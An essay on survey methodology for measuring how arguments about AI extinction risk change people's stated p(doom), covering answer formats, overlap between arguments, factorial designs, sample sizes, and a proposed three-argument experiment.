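In the AI Impacts poll, 65% of people gave the same p(doom) twice, but this doesn't necessarily mean that arguments about AI are unusually weak. In the three experiments where Jordan and colleagues compared answers before and after, 70% of people gave the same answer twice on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food, even though the experiments had clear average effects. Of those whose answers changed, half said their opinion had stayed about the same, and another 11% said it had moved in the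 opposite direction. This is another reason to compare people's answers instead of asking them to describe the change.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest measurement effect in this field appeared when a study changed the form of the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" study of the public, which Grace discusses, estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a million-fold, or nearly twenty halvings of the odds. By comparison, Argument A in the example above moved someone from 1% to 5%, which is less than two and a half doublings. The study also showed people examples of rare events, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone.

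With a gap this large, it makes little sense to quote a member of the public's p(doom) as a settled belief, but the change in it may be more trustworthy. Someone might say 2% before an argument and 4% after it. Asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the same person might say 1 in 50 million and then 1 in 25 million. Measured in percentage points, the argument looks useful in the first case and worthless in the second, but the likelihood ratio is about 2 in both.

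That holds only if the answer format lowers a person's odds by the same factor before and after the argument, and it might not. Someone who types a percentage can move from 2% to 4% out of vague unease, but after comparing extinction with lightning strikes, she may need a much better reason to move at all. The AI Impacts poll raises a similar question on a smaller scale, because its buttons drew lower starting answers than an empty box. To find out, a researcher would have to randomise the answer format as well as the argument. We would learn something about the second species argument if it doubled people's odds in both formats, but a doubling only among people who answered in percentages would mostly reflect how people use percentages.

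## Measuring how arguments overlap

Suppose a poll finds that each of two arguments persuades 20% of people. If both persuade the same people, together they persuade 20%. If they persuade entirely different people, together they persuade 40%. If being persuaded by one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be persuaded by the other, together they persuade 36%, because the second persuades a fifth of the 80% whom the first did not.

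Arguments can also overlap as evidence. When two of them rest on the same facts, a reader who treats them as separate reasons will raise her p(doom) too much. People may call both overlap in evidence and overlap in audiences "correlation", but we can learn little about one by studying the other.

### Reaching the same people

If each person in a poll reads only one argument, the poll can't show whether two arguments persuade the same people. In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, 20% of people raised their p(doom) after reading one argument. If each of the ten arguments would raise p(doom) for 20% of the public, the share who would respond to at least one could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, or 89% if responses were independent. AI Impacts published the individual answers, but they don't narrow this range.

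Even when people give several answers, the totals for each answer may not show how much the answers overlap. Among people who disagreed with the CAIS statement, 36.0% said other priorities mattered more and 21.6% said AI wasn't a threat yet. From those figures alone, the share who gave at least one of these reasons could be anything from 36% to about 58%. Rethink Priorities adds that the two themes commonly occurred together, as many people argued that other threats were more imminent. The share must therefore be below 58%, but we can't tell from the totals how far below.

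### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who puts the risk at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second argument with the same ratio is independent of the first, it raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second argument only repeats the first in other words, she should stay at 25%.

Most pairs of arguments probably fall somewhere in between. The general rule is

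combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second for someone who already knows the first.

If the second argument is worth 3 alone but only 1.5 to someone who already knows the first, she should end up at about 33%.

With ten arguments, the assumption of independence can matter more than the strength of any one of them. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* counts all its weak arguments together as one bit, on the grounds that most of them rephrase the single thought that AGI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. That one bit raises the essay's estimate from 13% to 23%, whereas ten independent arguments worth one bit each would raise it to more than 99%.

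The ten arguments on the AI Impacts list are much closer to being one argument than ten independent ones, but they don't overlap completely. The argument from catastrophic tools, for instance, would work even if AI systems were perfectly predictable, because the danger comes from what people do with the tools.

Arguments can overlap heavily as evidence and still persuade different people. The second species argument and the argument from competent non-aligned agents largely describe the same danger, but one reader may be persuaded by the comparison with gorillas and find a list of premises tedious, while another distrusts analogies and wants the premises. A campaigner could sensibly use both, though a forecaster should count them as roughly one argument. Arguments that have little to do with each other can also persuade the same person. For example, someone who is easily alarmed may respond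 both to the argument about engineered viruses and to the one about unreadable neural networks.

### Premises that the ten arguments share

An early draft by AI Impacts made some of the overlap explicit. It first described one scenario, in which AI systems outperform humans, take control and have different goals from humans, and then listed arguments that this would happen. The published list presents the arguments separately, so readers have to find the shared premises themselves. The table is one attempt to identify them, and some of its entries are debatable.

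| Argument | Needs AI with its own goals? | Needs rapid change? | Main risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Yes | No | Second species |
| Second species | Yes, but doesn't say so | No | Competent agents |
| Loss of control through inferiority | Only if systems manipulate people | No | Competent agents, speed |
| Loss of control through speed | No | Yes | Inferiority |
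| Catastrophic tools | No | For faster invention, not for wider access | Speed |
| Human non-alignment | No | Partly, since people have less time to prepare | Catastrophic tools, if one group seizes power with a new weapon |
| Powerful black boxes | No | No | Competent agents |
| Multi-agent dynamics | No | No | Any argument in which competition makes people careless |
| Large impacts | No | No | All the others |
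| Expert opinion | No | No | Whatever persuaded the experts |

The argument from competent agents, as presented on its fuller page at AI Impacts, works whether the takeover is quick or gradual. Evidence against a sudden takeover therefore weakens the argument without refuting it.

The arguments from speed and inferiority describe different ways humans could lose control, but they end with almost the same premise, that a future humans don't choose will probably be bad for them. A respondent who expects machines to choose well will reject both arguments at that step, and a poll would count this single disagreement against each of them.

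When two arguments share only a premise, combining their risks as if they were independent causes a smaller error than when they describe the same scenario. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems will have goals of their own, and that, if they do, each of two routes has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each route then carries a 10% risk, and treating the two risks as independent gives a total of 19%. If the routes are separate, the total should be 18%, so the error is small. If they are two descriptions of one route, the total should be 10%, and the 19% figure is nearly double that.

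A shared premise matters more when new evidence arrives. If she learned that AI systems will never have goals of their own, her estimate would fall from 18% to zero. If the two routes had depended on unrelated premises, losing one would have left her at 10%.

### Several arguments per person

The most direct way to study overlap between audiences is to give each person several arguments in random order and ask for a p(doom) after each. Ten arguments would probably tire people, but three might not. Ten arguments form 45 pairs, and someone who reads three arguments covers three of those pairs. With 1,500 people, about 100 would read any given pair.

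The random order helps researchers see which arguments readers treat as repetition. Suppose the second-species argument adds half a bit when people read it first, but only a tenth of a bit when they have just read the argument about agents. They may have thought it repeated the same point, or they may just have been tired. To tell which, a researcher can measure how much the second-species argument adds after an irrelevant text as long as the argument about agents.

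Random error can also make two arguments seem to appeal to different audiences when neither has changed anyone's mind. People's answers vary slightly because they can't remember or reproduce a number exactly. Someone whose answer between the two arguments happens to be too high will seem to go up after the first and down after the second. Over many people, this alone would produce a correlation of −0.5 between the two changes. A group that reads only irrelevant texts would show the same negative correlation, so researchers could compare the other groups with it.

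### Reach and clusters

MaxDiff tests already collect repeated judgments from each person. *Fossil fuels are harming our brains* (Kotcher, Maibach and Choi, 2019) used one to find which of ten messages about air pollution most concerned 1,644 American adults. The study estimated each person's score for every message from that person's choices.

The three highest-ranked messages were all about harm to children's brains, so a campaigner who used the top three would have made nearly the same point three times. To find a more useful set, Kotcher and colleagues ran a reach analysis. They defined a message's reach as the share of people who ranked it first or second out of the ten, and a pair's reach as the share who ranked either message that high. They then compared every possible combination. Analysts typically look for a set that greatly concerns at least 80% of the audience, which usually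 takes three to five messages.

The two messages that do best alone may not make the best pair, because they may reach many of the same people. In an invented example, 40 out of 100 people respond to message A, 38 to message B and 20 to message C. If 35 people respond to both A and B, the two together reach only 43. If nobody responds to both A and C, that pair reaches 60.

When reach is based on ranks, it can count people who find all ten messages unconvincing, because even they have a first and second choice. *TURF optimization*, a guide to the method from the survey software company Sawtooth Software, describes a version with an anchor, which is a fixed point on each person's scale, such as the point at which a message would make her act. The analyst can choose to count only messages above the anchor.

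Kotcher and colleagues also asked about attitudes before and after the whole exercise. Afterwards, people saw more harm in fossil fuels and wanted more clean energy, but we can't tell how much each of the ten messages contributed to that change.

Researchers can also use the individual scores to sort people into groups. *Experiences, Attitudes and Preferences of Postpartum Cisgender Women for HIV Prevention*, a study of health education, scored each woman's preferences and then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups of people who answer alike.

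For AI, researchers could look for the split found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, whose clusters of beliefs separate experts who see AI as a tool from those who see it as an agent. People with the first view might be persuaded by the arguments about catastrophic tools and human non-alignment but not by the two that assume AI has goals. If so, a campaign that used one argument of each kind would persuade more people than one that used two of the same kind. But clustering methods can divide people into groups even when their views vary smoothly, so researchers should check that the same groups appear in a second sample.

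### Two arguments and four groups

A two-by-two experiment measures directly whether two arguments add up. It assigns people at random to read neither argument, argument A, argument B or both, and compares the average change in each group. The interaction is

(both − A) − (B − neither),

or what B adds for people who have read A, minus what it adds for people who haven't. A negative interaction means that the arguments overlap, and a positive one means that each makes the other more persuasive. Frank Yates, one of the statisticians who developed such designs, pointed out that only an experiment of this type can assess an interaction, as *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reports.

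The measured overlap between two arguments can depend on the scale. In this example, arguments A and B are independent, each has a likelihood ratio of 3, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.

| Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% | +10 | 0 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 90% | −10 | 0 |

In percentage points, the same two arguments seem to strengthen each other among people who start with a 10% risk estimate and to overlap among people who start at 50%. In log-odds, their effects add up in both groups, so log-odds are the better scale here. Medical researchers also have to choose a scale when they measure how treatments interact, and Walter and Belo (2023) work through three in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

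The main practical difficulty is that estimating an interaction requires many people. A blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), explains the arithmetic. If N people are split evenly between two groups and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√N. If the same N people are split evenly among four groups, the standard error of the interaction is 4σ/√N, twice as large. An interaction as large as a main effect therefore needs about four times the sample, and an interaction half that size needs about sixteen times.

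The size of the interaction between arguments A and B depends on how much of B's effect disappears once people have read A. The table is for a case where B alone raises p(doom) by 3 points and the standard deviation is 15 points, the figure used for the AI Impacts poll. At 80% power, detecting B's effect would take about 780 people split between two groups, and detecting the overlap would take many more.

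| Share of B's effect that disappears after A | Sample relative to a test of B alone | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 times | about 3,100 |
| 70% | 8 times | about 6,400 |
| Half | 16 times | about 12,500 |
| A quarter | 64 times | about 50,000 |

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar example in which a first study has 100 participants and a follow-up tests whether a new condition reduces the effect. If the condition reduces it by 70%, the follow-up needs 800 participants. Simonsohn (2014), in *RCode validating 2n rule*, ran simulations for the simplest case, in which the effect disappears completely and each group must be twice as large as in the first study. It is optimistic to plan for one argument completely repeating another, since interactions are often modest in size, according to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*.

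Two-by-two designs can also save money if the treatments don't interact, because every participant helps to test both. If treatments A and B overlap, A's average effect across all four groups is smaller than its effect alone, so a researcher who reports the average as A's strength will understate it. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* says that a trial generally can't both test two treatments efficiently and measure their interaction well, and advises researchers to choose one purpose in advance.

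Even a perfect two-by-two experiment shows only how readers combine arguments, not how they should. If people's views shift twice as far after reading both the second species argument and the argument about agents as after reading either one alone, they may have found a separate reason in each, or they may have counted one reason twice. Judging which requires examining the arguments' premises.

### A survey that measures strength and overlap

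A first survey could use three arguments. Competent agents and second species share most of their premises, so they should overlap. Catastrophic tools shares few premises with either and should overlap less. To test all ten arguments and every pair of them, researchers would need 56 groups, but three arguments need only seven:

- One group reads two control texts.
- Three groups each read one of the arguments and a control text.
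- Three groups each read two of the arguments.

With 600 people per group, the survey needs 4,200. That is well under half the number in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. It would run like this:

1. Recruit adults with quotas for age, education and politics, and check their attention before assigning them to groups.
2. Ask how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, by 2100. People type a percentage and may use decimals.
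3. Show the first text, about 400 words long, and ask the question again.
4. Show the second text and ask once more. The order of the two texts is random.
5. Ask what the person's answer would be if AI systems turned out never to pursue goals of their own.
6. Ask the question in step 2 again a month later.

One control text could be about AI and music, as in the AI Impacts poll, and the other about AI and weather forecasts. The survey should introduce all the texts as "a short text about AI". If it introduced the control texts as arguments for a catastrophe, some readers might conclude that the case for catastrophe is weak and lower their estimates. The real arguments would then look stronger by comparison than they are.

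The main measure would be the change in log-odds between the first answer and the one after the second text, with answers below 0.1% counted as 0.1% and answers above 99.9% as 99.9%. If these changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, which a pilot would have to check, the survey could reliably detect an argument that moves people about a quarter of a bit more than the control does, and an overlap of about a third of a bit. A 400-word argument might move people by half a bit, since the articles and videos in Georgiadis's first study raised the average by roughly 0.7 bits, though without a control group. In that case the survey could detect an overlap if an argument lost about 70% of its effect on people who had already read another one, but probably not if it lost less. If the standard deviation were 3 bits, the survey would need four times as many people.

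Researchers could use the same groups to test whether the two arguments persuade the same people, by counting everyone whose odds had at least doubled by the end. If 20% doubled their odds after competent agents, 20% after catastrophic tools and 36% after both, being persuaded by one argument would seem independent of being persuaded by the other. Groups of 600 could easily distinguish 36% from the 20% expected if the arguments persuaded exactly the same people, but not reliably from the 40% expected if they persuaded entirely different people. The control group would show how many people double their odds by chance. Some people may respond a little to each argument and double their odds only after both, and their answers between the two texts would help to identify them.

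The question in step 5 is about the premises. If p(doom) falls sharply among people who read about competent agents but barely changes among those who read about catastrophic tools, readers have understood that only the danger from competent agents requires AI with goals. Because the question is hypothetical, the exact size of the fall is not very reliable.

Perhaps 70% of people would answer the follow-up. If half of each argument's effect remained, combining the three groups that each read one argument would give a good chance of detecting it. Each group alone might not be enough, so the follow-up could be more useful for testing whether the effects last than for finding which lasts longest.

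Before collecting answers, the researchers should publish the ranking they expect, for instance catastrophic tools first, then second species, then competent agents, as the AI Impacts poll suggested. Two people should independently write a version of each argument, and each version should go to half of that argument's readers. If second species ranked clearly above catastrophic tools in both versions, the expected ranking would be wrong. If the order depended on who wrote the text, the survey would be measuring the quality of the writing rather than the force of the arguments. If two arguments differed by less than a quarter of a bit, the researchers should report a tie.

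A campaigner with room for two arguments could choose the wrong pair even from a correct ranking. Second species and competent agents might rank first and second, but together persuade hardly more people than either does alone. If catastrophic tools ranked third but added its full effect to that of second species, she should use those two instead.
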